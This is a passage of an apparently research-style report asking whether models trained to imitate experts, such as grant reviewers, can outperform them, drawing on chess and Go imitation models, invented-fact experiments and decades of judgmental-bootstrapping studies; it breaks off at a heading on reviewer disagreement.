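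When experts choose from a list, voting likewise removes scattered mistakes but not a mistake that tempts many of them. In their denoising experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert false beliefs at random, independently of the other experts, for example by replacing one country with another. The experiment therefore tests only errors that a vote can remove.

A model that could not represent novelty would not penalise proposals for being new, but it also could not learn to favour them for that reason.

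### Whether a model learns the truth first

Neural networks tend to learn simple, widespread patterns before rare or complicated ones. So one possible reply to the argument above is that, if merit is simple and experts' mistakes are complicated, a developer could stop training after the network has learned merit but before it learns the mistakes. Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, is based on a similar hope.

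The simplest kind of network, a linear model, shows when this would work. Suppose its features are unrelated to one another and all its weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then moves each weight towards its final value at a speed proportional to the variance of the feature. After training for a time t, a feature with variance v has reached this share of its final weight:

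1 − e^(−vt)

Suppose a proposal's merit depends only on the soundness of its methods, which has a variance of 1. Novelty has a variance of only 0.1, because few proposals are novel. Reviewers correctly add one point per unit of soundness but wrongly subtract one point per unit of novelty. At t = 3, the model has learned 95% of the weight on soundness but only 26% of the penalty for novelty. Its mean squared error in predicting merit is about 0.01, compared with 0.10 once it fully matches the reviewers' scores. A developer who stops training early therefore gets a model that is more accurate than the average of an unlimited number of reviewers.

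Now suppose that reviewers wrongly favour famous laboratories. A laboratory's fame is an obvious feature with a variance of 1, while merit depends on a subtle point of experimental design with a variance of 0.1. At t = 3, the model has learned 95% of the bias towards fame and 26% of the effect of experimental design. It learns higher-variance features first, whether or not they relate to merit. Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but there is no general reason for them to learn true patterns before false ones.

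The reply is most convincing for odd mistakes that affect only a few proposals, and much weaker for broad prejudices, which are often simpler than the truth. For example, it is easier for a model to learn to prefer well-known laboratories than to learn what makes an experiment worth running.

Even where stopping early would help, the developer has to know when to stop. In the example with soundness and novelty, the model learns the rest of the penalty after t = 3, which keeps improving its fit both to the reviewers' scores it was trained on and to those set aside from training. The developer could find a better stopping point by comparing the model's predictions with how past projects turned out, but the model would then no longer depend on imitation alone.

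## Training experiments in chess, Go and invented facts

Chess lets researchers test imitation on real people's errors, because online players have ratings and a strong chess program can judge every move. Zhang and colleagues trained their ChessFormer models on games from Lichess, a free site where the average rating is around 1500. From about a billion games played in 2023, they kept those whose players were rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The cap fixes in advance how good the best expert in the training data can be, which nobody could do for grant reviewers.

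### What a low temperature did for ChessFormer

Each version has 50 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Zhang and colleagues gave it no rules, ratings or board, so in effect it plays blindfold. The game's result appears in the text only after the last move, so the model can't use it to choose moves.

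Each version of ChessFormer played 100 games against each of three settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program whose strength can be reduced. It lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move. To place Stockfish on the Lichess scale, Zhang and colleagues first had it play several hundred games against the Maia bots, which are programs that imitate human players. ChessFormer played no humans in this test, so its ratings are based on these two sets of games between programs.

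At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. A player with a 450-point lead should score about 93% against the weaker player, so only a very large calibration error could account for ChessFormer 1000's result. ChessFormer 1300's lead of roughly 200 points corresponds to a score of about 76% and is less certain. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. The other two exceeded theirs only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts.

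Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at the lowest temperature against Stockfish's weakest setting. For each position, they drew 100 alternative moves from the model at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They also checked how often the model's move was among those that Stockfish ranked highest:

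| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model improves by a relatively large amount in a few positions and little elsewhere. This fits their account of weak players, who may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. The model made about 38 moves per game, so it had many chances to avoid a blunder. It still chose Stockfish's preferred move only three times in ten.

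They also ran two smaller experiments. In one, five simulated experts sorted random data into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed enough and the temperature was low. In the other, several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperatures. This supports the general value of low temperature, but it doesn't test transcendence because the models weren't compared with the people who wrote their training text.

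### Why ChessFormer 1500 fell short

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to less varied data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, a vote would correct fewer of the better players' mistakes.

To check, they took a million games from each dataset and measured how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The choices became less varied as the cap rose, which their explanation predicts.

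The measurement is weak support, though. Between about move 16 and the endgame, most positions occur only once, so the measure leaves out most of the middle game. Players may also agree in the opening because they have all learned the same good moves, in which case lower variety means fewer mistakes without showing that the remaining ones are shared. ChessFormer 1500's training games also included those below 1000. Its players were stronger overall, so their vote should be at least as good, yet the model finished at about the same rating as the other two.

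Another explanation is that 1500 may be about as well as a network of this size can play blindfold after this much training, which would explain why all three models ended near that rating. The best evidence comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), whose code Zhang and colleagues built on. Karvonen trained a model of the same size on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1690. It won 64% of its games in one test and 70% in another against a version of Stockfish that he puts at about 1300. This implies a rating of roughly 1400 to 1450, below the average player in the training data.

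A model half the size, trained on the same games for the same number of passes, won 46% and 50%, so size mattered. Training on better games did not raise the larger model above the level the ChessFormers reached. The two studies used different rating scales, so their ratings are only roughly comparable.

Playing without a board may be part of the difficulty. Karvonen trained simple classifiers to read the position from the network's internal activity, and the best identified 99.6% of squares correctly. If its errors were independent across the 64 squares, it would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time. Some of those errors may come from the classifier rather than the network, but a single misplaced piece can cause a blunder.

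Training may also have stopped early. Zhang and colleagues' published settings list 100,000 training steps but spread the decline in the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, over 400,000. The rate was therefore still close to its peak when training ended, and longer training might have improved all three models.

The network's limits explain the results at least as well as a lack of variety in the data does, and both may have contributed. Training a larger network on the same games below 1500, with the board as input, could distinguish the two explanations. If it played well above 1500, the data would not have been the obstacle.

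### Maia and the blunders that a model can predict

The Maia models come closest to that test. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine networks that choose a move from the current board without looking ahead. Each was trained on players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Zhang and colleagues write that Maia inspired their work because the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500.

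Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, who built Maia, also report that every version plays above the rating range it was trained on. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose members "average out their idiosyncratic mistakes".

Other measurements disagree with one another. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024; a different Zhang from ChessFormer's) had people play the Maia version closest to their own rating. It performed at 1251 against players rated around 1100, a much smaller gain than the one from 1100 to 1500. Against players rated around 2500, the closest version was Maia 1900, which learned from 1900-rated players, and it performed at 2138. But Lichess has displayed a rating of 1686 on that bot's page, without explaining which games the number came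 from.

If the 2138 rating is right, Maia 1900 exceeded the top of its training range by about 140 points. That would count against the variety explanation, because 1900-rated players should be even less varied than those below 1500. If the 1686 rating is right, Maia 1900 fell below its training range, and a lack of variety remains a possible reason. The 2138 rating is better documented, but neither is conclusive.

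The Maia project gives better evidence about which mistakes survive a vote. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that developed Maia, reports that when a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time. Its accuracy on all moves was between 46% and just over 52%. The group points out that if weak players had chosen good moves mixed with random blunders, no model could have predicted the blunders.

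When Maia's most likely move is a blunder, lowering the temperature to zero makes the mistake certain. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which a pawn move, b6, is tempting but wrong. The Maia models predict that players stop choosing it at a rating of around 1500. A crowd of weaker players of any size would vote for it. Chess errors therefore include both kinds that matter for imitation, shared and scattered, and at the lower ratings the scattered ones are common enough for the vote to help overall.

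Later versions predict human moves better, but this doesn't necessarily make them stronger players. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that learned from 169 million games and takes the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes that Maia-2's objective is to match human play at a given level, mistakes included. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), whose design is unrelated to ChessFormer despite the name, raised the share of correctly predicted moves to 57.1% with the 79-million-parameter version of Maia-3. A version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%. When the network receives the board, size therefore has only a small effect on average prediction accuracy. It could have a larger effect on playing strength, since one move that the smaller network gets wrong can decide a game.

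### Imitating players who calculate

The gain from a low temperature does not extend to the strongest players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model, Allie, on 91 million blitz games, which usually give each player three to five minutes in total. Allie takes ratings as an input, so one network can imitate a beginner or a grandmaster. Online, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against the Maia models and several versions of Allie.

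At a temperature of 1 and with its rating set to match its opponent's, Allie performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, so it matched their strength almost exactly. Against players rated around 2500, it performed at only 2136, about 364 points lower, because its imitation was imperfect. When Allie was set to 2500 and its temperature was lowered so that it always played its most likely move, it reached 2260, a gain of about 124 points.

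Proposition 1 assumes perfect imitation, which Allie achieves for weak players but falls far short of for strong ones. If ChessFormer, which has a seventh of Allie's parameters, starts to fall short at a lower rating than Allie does, the shortfall could cancel whatever ChessFormer 1500 gained from the vote. A larger network might not help much. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size barely improved its predictions of human moves, and they think the main constraint is the supply of human games.

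Search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations, did help. A version of Allie that examined about 50 continuations per move, and more in positions where a person would think for longer, performed at 2528 against the same opponents, roughly the level of the players it imitated. The method goes beyond imitation training, because the search relies on an estimate of who is winning that Allie learned from game results.

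Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, write that imitation predicts human actions well but may not match the strength of experts. In chess and Go, they combined imitation with a search that penalizes departures from human-like moves. The combination played better than imitation alone and predicted people's moves more accurately.

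In *Matilda* (2026), adding search to a network that imitates Go players improved its predictions of professionals' moves but not amateurs'. A likely reason is that professionals calculate further ahead than the network can in a single pass. The network then misses good moves that the professionals found, and a vote cannot restore them because the network never learned to predict them.

An imitator can also end up in situations that its experts would have avoided. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this problem in chess networks that copy a program with search. The networks train on positions from the program's games, but they play less well without search and so reach different positions. The paper also cautions that claims of master-level play for such networks rest on ratings from online blitz or from games between programs, a caution that applies to Allie too.

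Go is also the best-known case in which programs surpassed human play. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that after reinforcement learning, the network won 85% of its games without any search against Pachi, one of the strongest open-source Go programs of the time. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, as did AlphaZero, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe as superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This report classes self-play as outcome training because the training signal is who won.

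The full systems also search, so their results don't establish that imitation held AlphaGo back and that training on outcomes alone removed the limit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports estimated ratings for KataGo, another program that learns through self-play. Without search, its network had a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. The estimate rose to 3063 with 8 simulated continuations per move, and to 4500 with 512, which is more than 600 points above the best human. These estimates assume that strength measured between programs carries over to games against people. Even so, training on outcomes did not by itself take KataGo's network past the best players. A fair test of imitation against self-play would compare two networks that both play with search or both play without it.

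A network without search can play above amateur strength. Monroe and colleagues cite work in which such networks reached grandmaster level by learning from the judgments of a strong chess program. These networks also learned by imitation, but the program they imitated evaluates positions far better than any person does.

### Invented facts

Abreu and colleagues built a setting in which they could assign the experts' errors, which researchers cannot control in records of chess games. They took the structure of a real database of facts, with about 25,000 entries and 54,500 links between them, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so the model under test could not have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts then wrote sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", some true in the invented world and some false.

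In the skill denoising experiment, each expert knew the same share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a small language model (GPT-2) answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

This large gain depends on the experts' errors being independent. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter theirs over many wrong ones. If 21 of those 80 had shared a false belief, their answer would have won the vote.

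To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 fields, made the experts better at some fields than others, and varied how strictly experts kept to what they knew. The strictest experts never wrote about a field in which they knew nothing, while the least strict wrote down a fifth of the facts in such a field and all of the facts in a field they had mastered. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and stricter experts produced better models.

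Even the loose end of the range is fairly strict, since real people may write a great deal about subjects they misunderstand. Abreu and colleagues cite shared misconceptions as the reason for the test, but as they describe it, they again corrupted facts separately for each expert. Giving many experts the same false belief would have been a harder test.

In the test of skill generalization, each expert knew a single field, and each question joined two facts from different fields. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger, billion-parameter model on all the single facts and on 80,000 examples that joined two facts within one field. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the cross-field questions correctly. Ignoring the first fact and giving the most common answer of the right type scores about 20%.

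The result also bears on the storage argument for skill generalization. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, the argument's condition was met unless the joining rule took more storage than 25,500 facts. Yet accuracy rose gradually as Abreu and colleagues added examples, with no sudden jump to a general rule. Either the rule takes a great deal of storage, or training favors simple solutions less strongly than the argument requires.

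Rephrasing the paragraphs of single facts raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the joined examples made no difference. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%. For example, when asked which award a film's writer received, the model would first name the writer and then the award. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the step turns the problem into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step. The model already had both facts, and the written step helped far more than the added variety did, so much of the difficulty lay in joining the facts without writing anything down.

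The fictional names also remove a complication in weak-to-strong training, which Zhang and colleagues count as evidence that models can improve on the sources of their training data. A strong model may already have learned the right answers in earlier training, and may use the weaker model's labels only to identify the task. A grant-scoring model built on a general-purpose language model could benefit in the same way. Its developers would then have trouble telling how much of its judgment came from the reviewers and how much from its other training data.

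### What the answer key contributes

All these experiments had a way to check the model's answers. Abreu and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, and in chess the result of a game decides who played better. Without Stockfish and the game results, Zhang and colleagues could still have seen that ChessFormer's moves became more uniform at low temperatures, but not whether it was avoiding more blunders or settling on moves like b6. A funder that trains a model on its reviewers' scores has no such check. It also has no equivalent of chess ratings, which researchers can use to judge how good each expert is.

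## Statistical models that outperform the judges they copy

Decades before anyone trained ChessFormer, psychologists tested models that imitated working experts on tasks with known answers. These models were much simpler than neural networks, usually a weighted sum of a few numbers. The method is called judgmental bootstrapping, and it produces a model of the judge. The judge can be anyone who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as a doctor or a loan officer.

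### How to build a model of the judge

A researcher first collects an expert's judgments of many cases and records the cues for each case as numbers. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments. Finally, the researcher applies those weights to new cases in place of the expert:

model's judgment = a + b₁ × (cue 1) + b₂ × (cue 2) + …

Outcomes play no part in any of these steps, so this is imitation training.

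For example, a regression on one grant reviewer's scores might give 2 + 0.5 × (rating of the methods) + 0.2 × (rating of the applicant's record). A proposal with a 6 for methods and a 5 for record gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 every time, although the reviewer might give it a 5 one day and a 7 another. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, argues that this occasion noise can only make judgments less accurate. The ratings don't predict the noise, so the regression averages it out. This averaging has roughly the same effect as a low temperature has for the single noisy expert in Proposition 3.

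The regression reproduces the expert's consistent errors. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an example from 1917, when a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Like the experts, the model put too much weight on the length of the ear.

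### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg's own test used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists worked from each patient's eleven scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The yardstick was whether the patient had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg built a model of each clinician, and another of the pooled judge, meaning the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings. The validities were:

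| | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Pooled | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg built the models on only 86 patients and tested them against the clinicians on the other 775, the models were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

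A typical model was still well below the best clinician, so most of these wins are not transcendence. The best model did exceed the best clinician, but it copied the clinician who ranked third, and nobody could have picked out that model without knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg tried other ways to find the best judge to copy, such as choosing the clinician who agreed most with the group or the one whose ratings a weighted sum predicted best, but neither was dependable.

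Pooling the clinicians' ratings improved accuracy more than modelling each clinician separately, and a model of the pooled ratings was slightly less accurate than the pooled ratings themselves. By Hogarth's formula, the increase in accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35 with pooling implies that two clinicians' ratings correlated at roughly 0.6, so pooling even an unlimited number of similar clinicians could barely have raised accuracy above 0.35.

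### When the model wins

The lens model equation explains these results. Its name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people perceiving the world through a lens of imperfect cues. The equation splits a judge's validity, r, into two parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is from those cues.
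- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how consistently the judge follows a rule of this kind.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It measures how closely the judge's rule matches the best one.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcome and in the ratings.

There are only two parts because regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the cues. The weighted sums can correlate with each other, as can the residuals, but a weighted sum cannot correlate with a residual. The model of the judge has no residual because it follows its rule perfectly, so its validity is G·Re.

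Suppose Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.75 and G is 0.8. The model's validity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The first term of the equation for the judge's validity is 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42, and the second is 0.47 × C. The judge's validity is therefore 0.47 if C is 0.1, which is lower than the model's, but 0.61 if C is 0.4, which is higher.

C is high when the judge knows something relevant that the model leaves out. The cues may matter in combination, as when a risky method is acceptable only if the team is experienced, or the judge may have information that isn't among the cues. The psychologist Paul Meehl's example of such information, which Armstrong applies to horse racing, is a broken leg. Someone looking at the horse would notice it at once, but a model built on past race results would not include it. If the judge departs from the model only because of tiredness, C is zero.

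C also depends on how well the researcher builds the model. In a study of 43 loan officers who predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, the models at first beat the officers only 23% of the time. Armstrong reports that some of the financial figures were badly skewed, and that the models beat the officers 72% of the time when a reanalysis used transformed figures. Much of the officers' apparent advantage had come from the scale of the figures rather than from knowledge that a weighted sum could not express.

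Rearranging the equation shows how much extra knowledge a judge needs to beat the model:

C > [G·Re / √(1 − Re²)] × √[(1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs)]

In the example, C must exceed about 0.30. This threshold falls as the judge becomes more consistent, because the model then has less noise to remove.

For the typical clinician in Goldberg's study, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and G was 0.68. C had to exceed 0.13 for the clinician to outperform a model of their own judgments, but it was only 0.08. Pooling the ratings removed most of the inconsistency and raised Rs to 0.89, which lowered the threshold for C to 0.09. Pooling also raised C to 0.13, so the pooled ratings outperformed their own model. C presumably rose because less noise obscured what the clinicians knew in common.

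In the same data, inconsistency accounted for little of the clinicians' error. Following their own rules perfectly raised their validity from 0.28 to 0.31, while following the best rule would have raised it to about 0.46. Averaging the ratings of 29 people barely improved the rule, raising G only from 0.68 to 0.72. If the clinicians had misjudged the weights in unrelated ways, averaging would have brought G close to 1, so most of the error in their weights was shared. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that a model will use a poor strategy if its judges share misconceptions.

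### Choosing graduate students

The early study closest to research judgment is Robyn Dawes's 1971 paper on admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology PhD programme, where a committee had to pick out promising future researchers. According to Armstrong, the committee placed each of 384 applicants in one of six categories, from immediate rejection to a fellowship offer. Dawes regressed these decisions on a few cues, including exam scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's previous university. The model's scores correlated with the committee's decisions at 0.78, and the committee admitted nobody the model ranked in the bottom 55%.

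*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) compares the committee's ratings and the model's with the ratings that faculty gave students after two to five years in the programme. The committee's average rating had a validity of 0.19, and the model's had 0.25. A regression trained directly on the outcome, the later faculty ratings, reached 0.38. Armstrong puts the model's correlation at roughly twice the committee's, for 19 students who had been in the programme for a year. The two accounts may describe different groups of students, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

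Another reason for caution is that faculty could rate only the students whom the committee had admitted, nearly all of whom had high committee ratings. This narrow range lowers the correlation between the committee's ratings and any other measure. The model's correlation falls less because its scores still vary quite widely among the admitted students.

This could matter a great deal. Suppose the committee and the model each had a validity of 0.40 among all applicants, and their ratings correlated at 0.78. If admission halved the spread of the committee's ratings, the committee's validity among admitted students would fall to about 0.21 and the model's to about 0.24. Those figures are close to the real ones, even though the model in this example is no better than the committee among all applicants. A funder that compared a model with its reviewers only on funded projects would face the same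 problem.

Wiggins and Kohen's study of grades, also from 1971, avoids this problem because the students' grades were available whatever the judges had predicted. The judges were psychology graduate students who forecast other students' first-year grades from ten cues. According to Dawes, the judges had an average validity of 0.33, and their models averaged 0.50. Armstrong reports that all 98 judges did worse than their own models, and that most of the models beat both the best judge and the judges' combined forecast.

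This result meets the strict standard for transcendence and also the higher standard of beating the panel. Averaging 98 forecasts should already have removed nearly all of the random error, so the models probably removed another kind of error as well. For example, if the judges all overreacted to certain unusual combinations of scores, a weighted sum could not have copied the mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* allows for this kind of gain, since a model reproduces only the errors it can represent. But the judges were students with no obvious expertise in forecasting grades, which left plenty of room for improvement.

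### How general the advantage is

Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the method improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He argued that people can therefore use it with confidence even when they have no outcomes to check it against, as would be the case for most decisions about research.

Later reviews mostly support the view that the models are slightly more accurate than the experts they copy. Armstrong found eleven published comparisons of experts with models of their judgments. The models were more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In one of the eight, managers forecast the number of advertising pages in *Time* magazine, and their models' errors were on average 6.4% smaller than their own. A model fitted to the actual page counts was more accurate still.

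Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. They left out studies in which judges received feedback as they went along, since real decision makers rarely do. The models were more accurate in 42 of the tasks. The figures below give the average gain, which is the model's validity minus the judge's:

| Field | Tasks | All judges | Experts | Novices |
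|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | – |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The gain for experts is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no gain. The largest figure in the table, for novices in psychology, comes from five tasks, four of them from a single study of eight students. The models showed no gain in the only study that compared experts and novices directly, which covered four kinds of weather forecast.

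The difference between experts and novices may not be real. In a second analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in 44 of the tasks. The overall gain rose to 0.23, and experts now gained more than novices (0.22 versus 0.17). They call for more studies that test both groups on the same tasks. The corrected figures are estimates of what the gain would be with better measurements, so a funder deciding whether to replace its reviewers with a model should expect a gain closer to the uncorrected figures.

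The models did worse than the judges in only one case on Armstrong's list. In that case, 116 interviewers in the Israeli army rated 26,197 conscripts on their chances of success. The outcome measured was whether a conscript later deserted, went to prison or got into other disciplinary trouble. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230, compared with 0.216 for the models of those interviewers. Armstrong points out that interviewers gave higher ratings to independent-minded conscripts, although there is little reason to expect them to cause less trouble. The models applied this mistaken rule more consistently than the interviewers did.

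The same thing could happen in science. Armstrong cites experiments in which journal reviewers were biased against surprising and important findings, and says that researchers with new findings should hope the system is unreliable. Unreliable reviewing makes individual decisions worse, but it also stops a shared prejudice from excluding an idea everywhere. Suppose reviewers reject a surprising but correct paper 80% of the time. If journals decide independently, an author who submits to five of them has a 67% chance of being accepted at least once. If all five used a model that gave the reviewers' most common verdict, they would all reject the paper.

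### Weights chosen at random

Dawes at first gave the same explanation as Goldberg, that a model extracts the expert's valid principles and leaves out the headaches and boredom. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build models with random weights. The assistant scaled each cue so that higher values pointed towards the outcome, drew the weights from a normal distribution and ignored their signs. Dawes compared 10,000 such models per task with the judges, with their models and with a rule that weighted every cue equally:

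| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

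Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every task, and equal weights beat the models of the judges in every task. In graduate admissions, a rule that ignored the committee's decisions altogether was far more accurate than one that imitated them. A model of the judge can therefore beat the judge without having captured any expertise in its weights. Much of the gain comes simply from applying a sensible rule the same way every time. (Equal weights even beat the regression on outcomes in some tasks, because there were too few cases to estimate the best weights reliably.)

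Dawes explains that moderately wrong weights reduce accuracy only slightly. For example, one rule might give double weight to the first of two cues, and another might give double weight to the second. If the cues are unrelated, the two rules' scores correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as applicants' exam scores and grades might, the scores correlate at 0.93, and the two rules will usually pick the same applicants.

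This result weakens the case for captured expertise but doesn't eliminate it, partly because people had to choose the random models' cues and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes leaves the choice of cues to people, and that choice can take knowledge. Armstrong describes psychiatrists whose predictions of which patients would become violent correlated at 0.49 with the patients' suspiciousness, which was unrelated to actual assaults. Including suspiciousness would have made a random model less accurate.

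The models of the judges also beat random weights in two of the five tasks. The difference is trivial for the clinicians but clearer for the ellipses, an artificial task by Yntema and Torgerson in which six people learned to judge the worth of ellipses from their size, shape and colour. They practised on 180 ellipses a day for eleven days and learned the right answer after each one. With that much feedback, they probably learned something about how much each cue mattered, and their models reflected this. Few experts get feedback of that kind, and reviewers of research get very little. Dawes was not quite ready to give up the idea that a model can "distill the essence" of an expert's knowledge, and Camerer compared models of judges against equal weights but did not settle when each does better.

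Weights matter more when good qualities conflict. If the two cues in the earlier example correlate at −0.5, the two rules' scores correlate at only 0.50. Research proposals may be like this, since the most original ones are often the least certain to work. A funder then has to decide how much risk to accept for more originality, and a model that copied reviewers could do much better or much worse than equal weights, depending on whether the reviewers were good.

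The studies also differ from modern imitation training because people chose the cues for the random models and decided whether each one counted for or against. A neural network that reads whole proposals has to learn both from the reviewers' scores. If reviewers treat an unfashionable topic as a fault, the network will learn to do so too, whereas a careful researcher might have left the topic out of the equation or reversed its sign. Models trained on the scores of scientific reviewers therefore have a harder task than Dawes's did.

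### Bail decisions and unfamiliar cities

Machine learning has since let researchers model judges with far more flexible equations. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. They predicted how defendants would behave if released, and also trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide. From this imitation of the judges, they concluded that a key problem is that judges treat "noise" as signal.

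A defendant's manner in court, for example, might sway a judge. An algorithm working from written records can't see this, so it leaves out the judge's reaction. This omission improves predictions if manner doesn't predict future behaviour and worsens them if it does. The C term in the lens model equation measures whether it does.

Bail records, like graduate admissions records, are missing some outcomes, because a court finds out what a defendant does on release only if a judge releases that person. Researchers can check what happens when an algorithm would jail someone the judge released, but not when it would release someone the judge jailed. Judges may also have aims besides preventing crime, so an algorithm that predicts crime better may not make better decisions.

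Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, has since described both kinds of error in the courts. The same judge treats cases differently from day to day, and a model of the judge would correct this inconsistency. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and a model would repeat those mistakes unless they came from inconsistency.

*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method where people had to predict something unfamiliar. The researchers were interested in forecasts for a new setting with no outcome data, such as a company's first shop in a foreign country. They asked 1,440 online participants in the United States to forecast the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one American, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. The participants were not experts,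 but the researchers could check every answer.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each participant's twelve forecasts for a city and used the curve in place of the forecasts. This reduced the average error, which had been about 16 degrees Fahrenheit, by 0.75 degrees. The gain was largest for southern cities and unclear for American ones. Averaging each participant's forecasts for the months before and after had a similar effect, which again suggests that the benefit came from removing scatter rather than from capturing anything subtle about the participants' knowledge.

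Half of the participants could also look up the temperatures of an American city of their choice before forecasting. Their average error was 3.4 degrees lower than the other group's, so this information reduced error more than four times as much as smoothing did. It helped least for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some participants did not know this. If someone forecasts that Sydney is hottest in July, a smooth curve through their forecasts will still peak in the middle of winter.

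## How much reviewers of the same research disagree

Hardy and colleagues could check their participants' forecasts against real temperatures, but Thelwall and colleagues point out that grant proposals have no gold standard of correct scores. Researchers can still measure the noise in reviewers' decisions by having two sets of reviewers judge the same work separately and counting the decisions that differ.

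### Two committees for the same paper

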